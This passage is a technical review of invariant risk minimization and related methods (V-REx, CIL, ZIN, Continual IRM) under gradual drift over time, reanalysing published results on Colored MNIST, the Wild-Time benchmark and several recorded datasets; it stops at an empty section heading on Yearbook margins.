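For a given $x$, this is always a combination of the same two vectors. Its average over a slice is also such a combination, because the average of a linear function is its value at the slice's average time. So any number of slices spans at most two dimensions.

Two dimensions are enough only if $d - r$ is at most 1, so that the representation discards at most one direction of the input. If five of ten inputs are effects of the label and the representation has to discard five directions, the theorem requires six dimensions. More complicated drift can supply more dimensions. A yearly sine wave whose timing differs between variables gives up to three, and adding a linear trend gives up to four. In general, the number of dimensions cannot exceed the number of independent patterns over time, no matter how many slices there are.

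The finite-sample guarantee of Ahuja and colleagues fails for the same reason. It requires the vectors to spread by a minimum amount in every direction, and with three or more inputs a linear trend leaves at least one direction with no spread.

Although IRM can succeed without general position, a linear trend can also cause an actual failure. In the linear counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues, let the means of the two spurious features drift steadily from $3Y$ and $Y$ to $Y$ and $3Y$:

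$$(3 - 2t)\,Y \quad \text{and} \quad (1 + 2t)\,Y, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Their sum has mean $4Y$ and the same variance at every moment. A predictor based on the sum passes the exact IRM constraint in every slice, so a thousand slices provide no more information than two.

The predictor keeps working if the same trend continues. At $t = 5$ the means are $-7Y$ and $11Y$, and their sum is still $4Y$, even though both features have changed a lot. The predictor fails if the drift changes direction, for instance if both means fall towards zero and then turn negative. Slices of a trend can show what is stable along that trend, but IRM is meant to find predictors that are invariant under other changes as well.

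### When the relation itself drifts

So far there has always been a stable relation to find. In real records the effect of a cause may also change over time, which the valid interventions of Arjovsky and colleagues exclude. Suppose that

$$Y = \theta X + \text{noise},$$

where $X$ has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise has mean zero and a fixed variance. The training data consist of eleven slices of equal size in which $\theta$ rises evenly from 1.0 to 2.0. In the next slice, which is the test environment, $\theta$ is 2.1.

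For a predictor $cX$, the risk in each slice is $(c - \theta)^2$ plus the noise variance, and the IRMv1 penalty is $4c^2(c - \theta)^2$. The penalty is zero in every slice only if $c = 0$, so a very strong penalty removes $X$ from the model. ERM gives the average coefficient, 1.5. V-REx also gives 1.5 for any penalty weight, because the values of $\theta$ are symmetric around 1.5 and the variance of the risks is smallest there. Training on the last slice alone gives 2.0.

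The excess risk is the part of the risk not due to the noise. The last column shows what would happen if the relation suddenly reversed instead of continuing to rise.

| Method | Coefficient | Excess risk at $\theta = 2.1$ | Excess risk at $\theta = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0 | 4.41 | 4.00 |
| ERM, or V-REx with any weight | 1.5 | 0.36 | 12.25 |
| Last slice only | 2.0 | 0.01 | 16.00 |

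If the drift continues, IRMv1 does far worse than ERM, which ignores time, and a model fitted only to the most recent slice does best. These figures hold when there is enough data to estimate each coefficient exactly. But if $X$ is Gaussian and the noise has variance 1, the model fitted to the last slice needs only five examples to beat ERM on average.

If the relation reverses, so does the order, and the zero predictor is the safest of the three. The training data are the same in both cases, so a penalty on changes between slices cannot show whether $X$ is a spurious feature about to fail or a real cause whose effect is growing.

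IRMv1 also cannot keep the stable part of a drifting effect. In the example, $\theta$ is never below 1 during training, so the effect of $X$ can be written as $X$ plus a smaller drifting part, $(\theta - 1)X$. IRM would still have to discard $X$ completely. If another cause $Z$, independent of $X$, had a fixed effect, a strong IRMv1 penalty would keep $Z$ and drop $X$, with the same excess risk of 4.41.

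Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to tolerate mild violations of invariance, because its solution should change smoothly with the data. Whether it does depends on the penalty weight. If $\theta$ has variance $V$ across the slices, IRMv1 prefers a coefficient near zero once the weight exceeds about

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{4V}.$$

In the example $V$ is 0.1, so the threshold penalty weight is 2.5. The best coefficient is 1.43 just below the threshold and 0.07 just above it. Ahuja and colleagues chose among penalty weights from 10,000 to 100,000 for Colored MNIST. At a weight of 10,000, a standard deviation of only 0.005 in $\theta$ would make IRMv1 discard $X$.

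Gradual shift can therefore place conflicting requirements on the penalty weight. Spurious relations that change slowly require a large weight, as in the three-variable model with $s = 10$ and $s = 10.1$, but slow drift in the causal relation requires a small one. A suitable weight may exist if the spurious relation changes much more than the causal one, but there may be none if they change by similar amounts.

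Research paper titles give a practical example of gradual concept shift. One of the tasks that Yao and colleagues assembled is to predict a paper's main arXiv category from its title. They report that "neural network attack" was first a popular keyword in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. Their examples include an earlier title about deep learning in adversarial settings, filed under security, and a later one about a black-box attack, filed under machine learning.

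Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of titles with this phrase are filed under security at first, that this share falls steadily to 20%, and that the rest are filed under machine learning. Over the whole period the phrase favours neither category, so ERM learns nothing from it. An invariance penalty would also discourage its use. Yet in the last slice, guessing machine learning whenever the phrase appears is right 80% of the time. Ignoring the phrase makes sense if other words in the title indicate the category reliably, or if the convention might suddenly change back. If the phrase is the main clue and the trend continues, ignoring it loses most of the title's information about the category.

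## Penalties designed for continuous time, tested on constructed drift

Much of the trouble with time slices comes from having to estimate something separately in each one. Continuous Invariance Learning (CIL), proposed by Lin and colleagues, avoids this by comparing the times at which different labels occur, whereas IRM and V-REx compare how well a model predicts labels at different times. A record may contain thousands of distinct times but only a few labels, so each label usually has plenty of examples.

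### Predicting the time instead of the label

A relation is invariant over time if, once we know the features $\Phi(X)$, the time $t$ tells us nothing more about the label $Y$. This kind of independence is symmetric, so the label then tells us nothing more about the time either. CIL tests the second version:

1. One regressor, $h$, predicts the time from the features.
2. Another regressor, $g$, predicts the time from the features and the label.
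3. The penalty is the amount by which $g$ has a lower mean squared error than $h$.

The full objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\,\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(w(\Phi(X)), Y\right) + \lambda\left(\left(h(\Phi(X)) - t\right)^2 - \left(g(\Phi(X), Y) - t\right)^2\right)\right].$$

The error of $g$ enters the objective with a minus sign, so maximising over $g$ makes $g$ as accurate as possible. Training alternates between a step that improves $g$ and a step that updates everything else. The paper's pseudocode does not match this objective, because it raises the error of $g$ and leaves $g$ out of the feature update. A reimplementation of CIL should follow the objective.

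Theorem 2 of the paper describes what a zero penalty means. It assumes that $h$ and $g$ are flexible enough to output the true average time for any input. Their lowest possible errors are then the variances of $t$ that remain given the features, without and with the label, and the difference between these is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(X), Y] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(X)]\right)^2\right].$$

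The penalty is therefore zero exactly when, for given features, the average time is the same for every label.

In a version of Colored MNIST where time runs from 0 to 1, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first half and 80% in the second. The average time is 0.485 for images whose colour agrees with the label and 0.583 for the rest, which gives colour a penalty of 0.0012. For shape, both averages are 0.5 and the penalty is zero. With 50,000 images, the difference between the two averages for colour has a standard error of only about 0.004, regardless of the number of distinct times.

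The size of the penalty depends on the unit of time. Measuring time from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the penalty by a million, so a penalty weight means little without the unit.

Lin and colleagues also bound the gap between the trained model's objective and the best possible value. If the optimisation is accurate and stable, this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples. But the proof assumes the objective is strongly convex in the model and strongly concave in $g$, which is generally false for deep networks. A low objective also doesn't guarantee the model has stopped using a spurious feature.

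### Why matching the average time is a weak condition

Full independence would require the whole distribution of times, given the features, to be the same for every label, but CIL matches only the average time. With two labels, this is weaker than the exact IRM condition applied at every moment, because the expected value of a two-valued label determines its distribution.

In the colour example, the CIL penalty is zero whenever the reliability of colour is uncorrelated with time, even if that reliability changes a lot. The table compares several patterns in which colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time, and 85% on average.

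| Agreement of colour with the label | Variance of the agreement rate | CIL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 90% to 80% halfway | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| Falls steadily from 90% to 80% | 0.00083 | 0.00054 |
| One sine wave starting at 85% | 0.00125 | 0.00050 |
| Ten sine waves starting at 85% | 0.00125 | 0.000005 |
| One cosine wave, from 90% to 80% and back | 0.00125 | 0 |

With 50,000 images, chance alone would produce a penalty of about 0.000003, even if the regressors only had to learn one average for each combination of colour and label. CIL would therefore barely detect ten years of a yearly cycle, and it would not detect a single symmetric fall and rise at all. Quarterly slices would reveal either pattern if each slice held enough data.

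Lin and colleagues note that their theory also holds when $t$ is a vector, so the regressors could predict several functions of time, such as the date and the position in the yearly cycle. This would repair both failures in the table, but choosing the functions, like choosing slices, requires some idea of the pattern.

### A thousand slices with a single jump

CIL's most striking result is on Colored MNIST split into 1,024 environments, where it scored 67.2% on the test environment, compared with 51.7% for V-REx and 50.4% for IRMv1. Seven other invariance methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3%, the highest being the game-based method of Ahuja and colleagues.

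This dataset contains no gradual shift. Lin and colleagues assigned random times from 1 to 512 to images from the first original environment, and from 513 to 1,024 to images from the second. Colour's reliability therefore drops once, from 90% to 80%, and is constant before and after. The experiment shows that CIL can work with about 50 images per slice, while IRMv1 and V-REx as usually computed cannot.

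Merging the slices back into two halves would restore the original task, on which IRM and V-REx do about as well as CIL does here. So CIL recovers roughly the accuracy that the other methods lose when the record is sliced. A jump halfway through the record is also the easiest case for CIL, because no other pattern within the same range gives colour a larger penalty.

### Colored MNIST with continuous drift

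In a second version of Colored MNIST, the reliability of colour does drift. It follows either a straight line or a sine wave over 1,000 time points, while shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time. Lin and colleagues ran IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO with 2, 4, 8 and 16 slices and reported the best result for each method. The in-distribution figures are accuracies on the training data.

| Method | Linear, in-distribution | Linear, OOD | Sine, in-distribution | Sine, OOD |
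|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 13.5% | 87.3% | 16.1% |
| Group DRO, best slicing | 99.2% | 30.3% | 99.2% | 30.2% |
| IRMv1, best slicing | 51.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| V-REx, best slicing | 82.1% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| V-REx, all time points | 79.0% | 41.9% | 80.0% | 42.2% |
| CIL | 57.4% | 57.2% | 69.8% | 59.5% |

Models can score near 50% for different reasons. IRMv1 is at chance on both training and test data, so it has apparently learnt nothing useful, as would happen if a strong penalty had pushed it to a constant output. V-REx scores about 49% OOD with linear drift, but its 82% in training shows that it still uses colour or has memorised images. Group DRO's 99% in training can only come from memorising, because the label noise is random.

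CIL has the highest OOD accuracy, but it is still far below the 75% ceiling. With linear drift, its accuracy is about the same in training and OOD, which suggests that it ignores colour. If so, its 57.2% accuracy means that it puts only about 64% of the digits in the correct half, 0–4 or 5–9, so it has lost most of the useful feature along with the spurious one. With sine drift, training accuracy is ten points above OOD accuracy, so CIL probably still relies to some extent on colour or memorisation.

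The results also vary a lot between runs. With sine drift, CIL's lead over V-REx is 4.5 points, while its standard deviation over five runs is 8.7 points, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that CIL is better.

Lin and colleagues suspected overfitting and repeated the experiment with features from a fixed, pretrained network, training only a linear layer on top. These are the best OOD results for each method, over all the slicings and the original time points:

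| Method, fixed features | Linear, in-distribution | Linear, OOD | Sine, in-distribution | Sine, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.8% | 10.6% | 85.2% | 10.6% |
| IRMv1 | 75.7% | 52.1% | 76.2% | 52.4% |
| V-REx | 78.1% | 47.0% | 70.2% | 62.2% |
| CIL | 70.3% | 62.2% | 72.5% | 67.8% |

These results are much better evidence for CIL. Its lead over the next-best method is 10 points with linear drift and nearly 6 with sine drift, with standard deviations of only 1.4 and 0.4 points. It covers about half the distance from chance to the ceiling with linear drift and about 70% with sine drift. The improvement suggests that the earlier scores were low largely because of how the whole network was trained, not because the penalty could not identify colour.

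### How much the number of slices matters

The synthetic "Logit" data are simpler. Each of 2,000 training examples has a two-dimensional invariant feature and a 20-dimensional spurious one, and time runs from 0 to 100. The invariant feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the reliability of the spurious feature follows a line or a sine wave. (The printed formula uses labels 0 and 1, for which changing the sign has no effect on label 0, so the labels were presumably coded as $-1$ and 1.)

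Lin and colleagues give only test accuracy for these data. ERM scored 25.3% with linear drift and 36.2% with sine drift, both well below chance, so the spurious relation must have largely reversed at test time. CIL scored 61.0% and 76.3%. The other methods depended strongly on the slicing:

| Number of slices | IRMv1, linear | IRMv1, sine | V-REx, linear | V-REx, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.1% | 66.2% | 39.7% | 59.8% |
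| 4 | 55.4% | 69.9% | 55.8% | 64.1% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 56.0% | 50.8% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 47.9% | 59.0% | 46.5% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 30.7% | 56.9% | 44.1% | 67.8% |

IRMv1's accuracy fell by about 15 points when the number of slices rose from four to five, although each slice still held 400 examples. With 100 slices of 20 examples each, its accuracy under linear drift was 25.9%, about the same as ERM's. V-REx did best with four slices under one kind of drift and with eight under the other. Choosing the best slicing requires the test accuracies, which a user would not have, so CIL has an advantage in needing no slices.

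CIL's lead is less certain than it appears in the paper's main table for these data. The table gives V-REx's best result under linear drift as 46.5%, with eight slices, but the detailed results include 55.8% with four. Using the higher figure, CIL leads V-REx by about 5 points instead of 14. Over three runs, the standard deviations are 6.6 points for CIL and 12.5 for V-REx.

Some entries also look like copying errors. V-REx with 100 slices of the Logit data has exactly the same mean and standard deviation as V-REx with 1,000 slices of Colored MNIST, so the table here stops at 16 slices.

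On the drifting Colored MNIST, without fixed features, the number of slices made less difference. V-REx scored between 45.5% and 49.3% OOD with 2 to 100 slices of linear drift, and about 42% with 500 or 1,000. IRMv1 stayed near 50% almost throughout. One possible reason for V-REx's 45.5% with two slices is that the two halves of a steady trend differ on average by only half the total change, so the variance between them is a quarter of what a jump between the same endpoints would produce. Small samples cannot explain that score, since each slice held about 25,000 images.

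CIL also has settings to tune. Lin and colleagues used penalty weights from 100 to 100,000 on different datasets, including 10,000 for Logit and 8,000 for Colored MNIST, and give no rule for choosing them without test data.

### Learning where to divide the record

Another option is to keep the IRM penalty and let the method find the environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, first prove that this is impossible from inputs and labels alone. Their example uses two processes that produce identical pooled data:

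| Process | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% |
| Reversed version | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments |

In both processes, with equal amounts of data from each environment, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Shape is the invariant feature in the first process and colour in the second, but the two processes can't be told apart from the pooled data. The theorem extends this to other distributions, showing that one can always construct a second process with the same pooled distribution but different invariant features.

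Methods that infer environments without further information must therefore rely on a built-in assumption. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first trains an ordinary model and then looks for a division of the data under which that model appears least invariant. This works if the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. EIIL scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST but 17.8% on the reversed version, where ERM correctly relies on colour. IRM, given the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

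ZIN uses auxiliary information $Z$, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded. A small network $\rho$ reads only $Z$ and divides each example's weight among $K$ environments. The objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\ldots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_{\rho_k}(w,\Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(w_k,\Phi)\right],$$

where $R_{\rho_k}$ is the loss weighted by the examples' shares in environment $k$. Each bracket measures how much a separate classifier $w_k$ would improve on the shared classifier $w$ there. The network $\rho$ looks for the division that makes this improvement largest, and the features have to make it small. In practice, ZIN replaces the brackets with squared gradients, as IRMv1 does. It first learns the division while fitting an ordinary model, then fixes it and trains with the penalty.

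The guarantee depends on two conditions:

1. Given the invariant features, no division based on $Z$ provides further information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ reveals that its relation to the label changes.

Both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, under some further assumptions about the features. ZIN drops some invariant features if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. With time as $Z$, the first condition fails if the causal relation itself drifts. An experiment illustrates the second condition with data spread over a two-dimensional space, where the spurious relation changed along only one coordinate. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 77.2% when it used that coordinate and 16.8%, about the same as ERM's, when it used the other.

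A learned division can also group times that are far apart. In the cosine example, the first and second halves of the record have the same average reliability, so both CIL and a split into halves miss the change. Separating the middle of the record from its two ends gives environments in which colour agrees with the label about 82% and 88% of the time. But if $\rho$ is too flexible and every example has its own timestamp, this function of time could sort the examples by label. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that a division based on each example's identity violates the first condition.

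The main ZIN simulation uses time as $Z$, but again the reliability of the spurious feature jumps once, halfway through the record. ZIN came within 0.7 points of IRM given the true boundary in all six settings, for both average and worst accuracy over four test environments. In the hardest setting, the worst accuracy was 7.6% for ERM, 64.7% for ZIN and 65.3% for IRM. The spatial experiments come a little closer to gradual change. When the reliability was 99.9%, 90%, 80% and 70% in four regions, ZIN's worst accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 83.8% for IRM given the four regions. ZIN used two inferred environments by default, and changing that number had little effect on its results.

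More auxiliary information is not always better. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious feature, ZIN's worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute to 67.3% with seven. But when the task was to classify land cover from satellite data, OOD accuracy was 66.1% with location and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin, Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to climate being informative about the label itself, which violates the first condition.

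In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues propose TIVA, a method that learns to divide the data into environments using attributes in the data that are independent of the label. It therefore needs no separate record of time or place. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the paper places extra conditions on the data.

A later comparison by a different group is less favourable to ZIN. Wang, Lai and Zhong reran the simulation with a jump in time while testing their total-variation method:

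| Method | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM with the true boundary | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| TIVA | 82.7% | 81.4% |
| ZIN | 79.2% | 73.4% |

Here ZIN's worst accuracy is 12 points below IRM's, but the absolute numbers are doubtful. In the stated setting, the invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the reliability of the spurious feature averages 50% over the four test environments. No predictor could then average more than 80%, yet the paper reports up to 89%. The setting is probably misprinted, so the figures are useful for comparing methods within this experiment but not for comparisons with the original one. Neither this experiment nor Lin and colleagues' constructed tests of CIL compare CIL with ZIN.

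### Environments that arrive one at a time

CIL and ZIN need the whole record at once. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) considers a model that receives environments in sequence and cannot return to earlier data, for example when hospitals take turns training a shared model. With only one environment available at a time, IRM reduces to ERM.

Their approach carries information forward as a probability distribution $q$ over the model's parameters. After each environment, the current distribution becomes the starting point for the next, and training minimises

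$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q \,\|\, q_{\text{prev}}\right),$$

together with a version of the IRM constraint. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the previous distribution. It is infinite if $q$ gives weight to parameters that the previous distribution excluded. Alesiani and colleagues argue that only models compatible with every environment so far can therefore survive. But a Gaussian distribution, for example, never excludes any parameters completely, so this argument would hold only loosely for it.

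They tested the idea on a version of Colored MNIST with odd and even digits and the usual reversal of the correlation between colour and label at test time. The best of their three methods had a test accuracy of 46.0% after two environments, 47.1% after six and 31.0% after ten. ERM, IRMv1 and standard methods for sequential learning scored 25% or less.

However, none of these results is better than chance, and the ceiling is again 75%. After two environments, the best method classified only 51.4% of the training images correctly, so it may have learnt very little. Its accuracy also fell when there were ten environments, although more environments should make a spurious feature easier to detect. The main obstacle seems to be training on the environments in sequence, since IRMv1 reached 67.5% and one of the new methods 66.6% when both environments of the usual Colored MNIST were available together.

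Alesiani and colleagues also tried EIIL on data from a single environment. With 50,000 images, it raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 9.7% to 67.2%, but with 1,000 images the accuracy stayed at about 13%. The success with 50,000 images depends on ERM preferring colour, so the reversed version of Colored MNIST is a reason not to rely on EIIL elsewhere.

### Allowing the relation itself to drift

CIL, ZIN and Continual IRM all look for features whose relation to the label stays fixed. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) relaxes this for linear regression by splitting the coefficients at time $t$ into two parts:

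$$\gamma_{0,t} = \beta^{\text{inv}} + \delta_t^{\text{res}}.$$

The first part, $\beta^{\text{inv}}$, describes some of the relation at all times, and one can estimate it from the whole historical record. The second part explains what remains at the time of interest, so it has to be fitted to data from around that time. Under the method's assumptions, the first part is useful for prediction on its own when no recent data are available, and one can add the second when they are. The decomposition applies to linear models, so it does not replace CIL for images, but it lets one estimate drift in a feature's relation to the target instead of discarding the feature.

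## Results on real data collected over time

Nobody knows which features in real data, if any, are spurious, so the usual test is whether a model trained with IRM or V-REx on earlier data predicts later data better than one trained with ERM. A negative result is hard to interpret because the penalty may have been poorly tuned, or the data may contain no spurious feature of the kind it targets.

### The design of Wild-Time

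Wild-Time, the benchmark assembled by Yao and colleagues, has five datasets and six tasks. A model has to predict:

- a student's gender from a yearbook portrait;
- which of 62 types of land use a satellite image shows;
- whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within 15 days;
- whether a patient will die in hospital;
- which of 11 news categories a HuffPost headline belongs to;
- which of 172 categories a research paper belongs to, given its title.

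The two hospital tasks use the same records from MIMIC-IV, a public database. Yao and colleagues selected datasets in which performance drops substantially and gradually after the training period. They excluded a drug-discovery dataset because its drop was sudden, and a weather dataset because it had no clear drop.

In the main test, a model trains on all the data up to some year and then predicts the later data. Yao and colleagues tried split years that put 40% to 80% of the record in the training period and kept the one with the largest gap between ERM's in-distribution and OOD scores. If anything, this choice works against ERM, because part of such a gap comes from ERM doing worse on the later data by chance. They chose the other settings using held-out data from the training years.

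IRM's environments are the overlapping time windows described earlier. HuffPost, for example, has four training years, so two-year windows give the environments 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015. V-REx is not among the benchmark's 13 methods, so the results provide no evidence about it.

| Task | Training years | Test years | ERM, training years | IRM, training years | ERM, test years | IRM, test years |
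|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 46.6 | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| Readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| Mortality | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 72.9 | 76.2 |
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Paper titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 35.8 |

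The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for mortality, where the score is the area under the curve (AUC) multiplied by 100. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The main paper places the satellite split after 2015, but the image counts in the supplement match a split after 2012.

Each score is an average over only three runs. On Yearbook, mortality and HuffPost, the difference between ERM and IRM is small compared with the variation between runs; on mortality, for example, ERM's standard deviation is 9.0 points. On readmission, IRM scores 4.8 points lower than ERM, a difference of less than two standard errors. IRM is clearly worse only on satellite images and paper titles, by about 13 standard errors each.

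Both gaps are already present in the training years, when IRM is 11.5 points worse than ERM on satellite images and 7.5 points worse on titles, so most of the problem is that IRM learnt the task less well. On satellite images, IRM loses less accuracy than ERM between the training and test years, 1.6 points against 4.0, but it starts from a much lower level.

### Whether incremental training explains the losses

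One possible explanation is that IRM was trained differently from ERM. In the main paper, Yao and colleagues write that they trained the invariance methods incrementally, at each point in time, and ERM on all the years together. An incrementally trained model tends to forget earlier years, which could lower its accuracy.

In the supplement, however, Yao and colleagues mention incremental training only for a separate streaming evaluation that updates models over time. For the fixed split, they describe drawing mini-batches from the whole training period. In the instructions for their code, they also add an "offline" option for the fixed split. IRM was therefore probably not trained incrementally in the results above.

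Incremental training cannot easily explain IRM's score of 35.8% on paper titles, because the four methods that did train incrementally scored between 50.2% and 50.4% in the test years, better than ERM. Incremental training favours the most recent years, which seems to help on this task. It remains a possible explanation on satellite images, where the incremental methods scored about 44%, close to IRM's 45.0%. But two self-supervised methods also scored about 45% there, so a low score on that task does not specifically indicate incremental training.

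Sampling may matter more, because for IRM Yao and colleagues drew equally from each window regardless of how many examples it held. In the satellite data, 74% of the training images come from 2010–2012. If training drew equally from all nine possible three-year windows, those years would supply only about 28% of the images. Over 3,000 updates of 64 images each, training would use each image from 2002–2009 about seven times on average and many of the later images not at all. The supplement lists only three windows for this task, so the actual proportions may differ, but any scheme that draws equally from each window underweights the years with the most data.

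Short training may also have hurt IRM on paper titles. Each method had 6,000 updates of 64 titles, or 384,000 titles in total, from a training set of about a million. When Yao and colleagues cut the share of data used for training from 90% to 30%, the test accuracy of both ERM and IRM hardly changed. The number of updates therefore seems to limit accuracy more than the amount of data does, which puts a method that learns more slowly at a disadvantage.

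### The choice of windows

The supplement also reports what happens to IRM's test scores when the windows change:

| Task | Main result | Without sliding windows | Shorter windows | Windows that do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 80.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 (4 years), 79.5 (2 years) | 77.2 |
| Satellite images | 45.0 | 45.3 | 48.5 (2 years) | 49.7 |
| Readmission | 56.5 | 57.9 | – | 54.3 |
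| Mortality | 76.2 | 76.3 | – | 73.1 |
| HuffPost | 70.2 | 71.7 | – | 69.6 |
| Paper titles | 35.8 | 35.1 | – | 38.9 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that sliding windows improve the invariance methods, but IRM's average score improved on only two of the six tasks, Yearbook and paper titles. They also conclude that shorter windows make the results marginally worse. This is true of IRM on Yearbook, where the main result used five-year windows. However, the differences there are at most about one point, and the standard deviations are between 2.7 and 3.5 points. On satellite images, shortening the windows from three years to two raised IRM's accuracy by 3.5 points.

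Overlapping windows did better on four tasks, and separate windows did better on satellite images and paper titles. On satellite images, separate windows closed about half of the gap between IRM and ERM, which is further evidence that the gap came at least partly from how the data was divided and sampled. Even with separate windows, IRM remained 4.4 points behind ERM on satellite images and 7.1 points behind on paper titles.

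It is unclear what the environments were in the hospital tasks. MIMIC-IV gives dates only as three-year blocks, and the training period contains only two blocks. Yet the supplement lists three windows for readmission and four for mortality, each of length three.

### A weak penalty and a limited gap to close

Yao and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 on every task, and by default their code applies the penalty from the first update. That weight is much smaller than the value of about 19 above which IRMv1 favours shape over colour on Colored MNIST. The Wild-Time results are therefore weak evidence about what a strong penalty would do.

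A stronger penalty could help only where later data differ in a way that a model could have anticipated. As a check on how much there was to gain, Yao and colleagues also trained ERM on data from all the years, including the test years:

| Task | ERM trained on the past | ERM trained on all years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission | 61.3 | 57.2 |
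| Mortality | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Paper titles | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because the training data seem to have included some of the test examples. Even so, the gaps are large for Yearbook and mortality but only 3.7 points for satellite images. On readmission, adding data from the test years made the score worse, reversing the gap, although Yao and colleagues describe a large gap on every task. The readmission results therefore provide little evidence about robustness to time.

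On Yearbook, IRM closed 1.0 points of the 15.1-point gap. Accuracy did not fall steadily after 1970, since models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. This looks more like fashions coming and going than a continuing trend. A spurious feature such as hairstyle could produce this pattern, and an invariance penalty ought to help in roughly this situation.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate covariate shift from concept shift. They also suggest that an invariant relation may hold only for a certain period, so one would have to work out when to replace it. If that happens in these datasets, no penalty weight would fix the problem.

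### Continuous Invariance Learning on recorded data

Lin and colleagues tested IRMv1, V-REx and their own method, CIL, which checks whether the label helps to predict the time once the features are known. Although they treat all their datasets as having a continuous index, that index is often not the date on which the data were collected:

| Task | Index | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
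| Is a house's price above that year's average? | Year of construction | 1900–1950 | 1950–2000 |
| Is an insurance claim fraudulent? | Customer's age | 19–49 | 50–64 |
| Is a server's processor load above 13%? | Minute of the day | All other hours | 10:00–15:00 |
| Yearbook | Year of the portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |

Only Yearbook tests whether a model can predict the future. The house-price task tests models on newer houses, but it groups houses by year of construction, not year of sale. The insurance task tests whether a model trained on younger customers works for older ones. The server task uses data from the payment company Alipay, with training data from both before and after the held-out hours. The operator of such a system would normally have data from those hours on earlier days, so the task is somewhat artificial.

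The first three tasks gave these OOD accuracies:

| Method | House prices | Insurance | Server load |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 72.8% | 57.4% |
| IRMv1, wide slices | 73.5% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| IRMv1, original index | 75.4% | 52.1% | 66.2% |
| V-REx, wide slices | 71.3% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| V-REx, original index | 68.8% | 72.9% | 64.0% |
| CIL | 79.3% | 75.0% | 71.3% |

The wide slices are decades for house prices, five-year age groups for insurance, and single hours for server load. With the original index, each year or minute is a separate environment.

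CIL comes first on all three tasks, but some of its leads are smaller than they seem. Lin and colleagues report that it beats the best other method on house prices by over 5 points, but in the table it leads IRMv1 with yearly environments by only 3.9 points. ZIN, which learns where to divide the record, reached 77.5%, 1.8 points behind CIL. On insurance, V-REx reached 74.4% when the customers were divided into just two age groups, 0.6 points behind CIL.

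IRMv1 and V-REx did not consistently improve on ERM. V-REx was worse than ERM on both versions of the house price data, despite a higher training accuracy. This may be because the labels are noisier for houses from some decades than from others. On insurance, IRMv1's accuracy fell from 71.5% with two age groups to 52.1% with the finest division. This drop would be expected if small slices make the penalty too noisy, but on house prices IRMv1 did best with the finest division.

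Server load is the most favourable result for the penalties on recorded data. IRMv1 and V-REx with hourly slices both beat ERM by more than 8 points, with standard deviations under 1 point. One-minute environments with 30 examples worked about as well as one-hour environments with 1,800, although the theory of noisy slices might have predicted a collapse at 30 examples, as happened on Colored MNIST with about 50. Accuracy on the training hours stayed near 90%, so the models were not simply giving a constant output. Presumably the relation between the inputs and the load varies enough over the day to stand out from the noise.

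CIL gained a further 4.8 points over IRMv1 on this task. Its accuracy was 8.7 points below ERM's on the training hours (81.3% against 90.0%) and 13.9 points above it on the held-out hours. The penalty weight mattered little, and any value from 1,000 to 1,000,000 gave about 70%. The size of the small networks that predict the time mattered more. Accuracy ranged from 64.2% to 71.3% over five sizes, and the main result is the highest of these. With the smallest networks, CIL would have scored below IRMv1.

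### Recomputing the Yearbook margins

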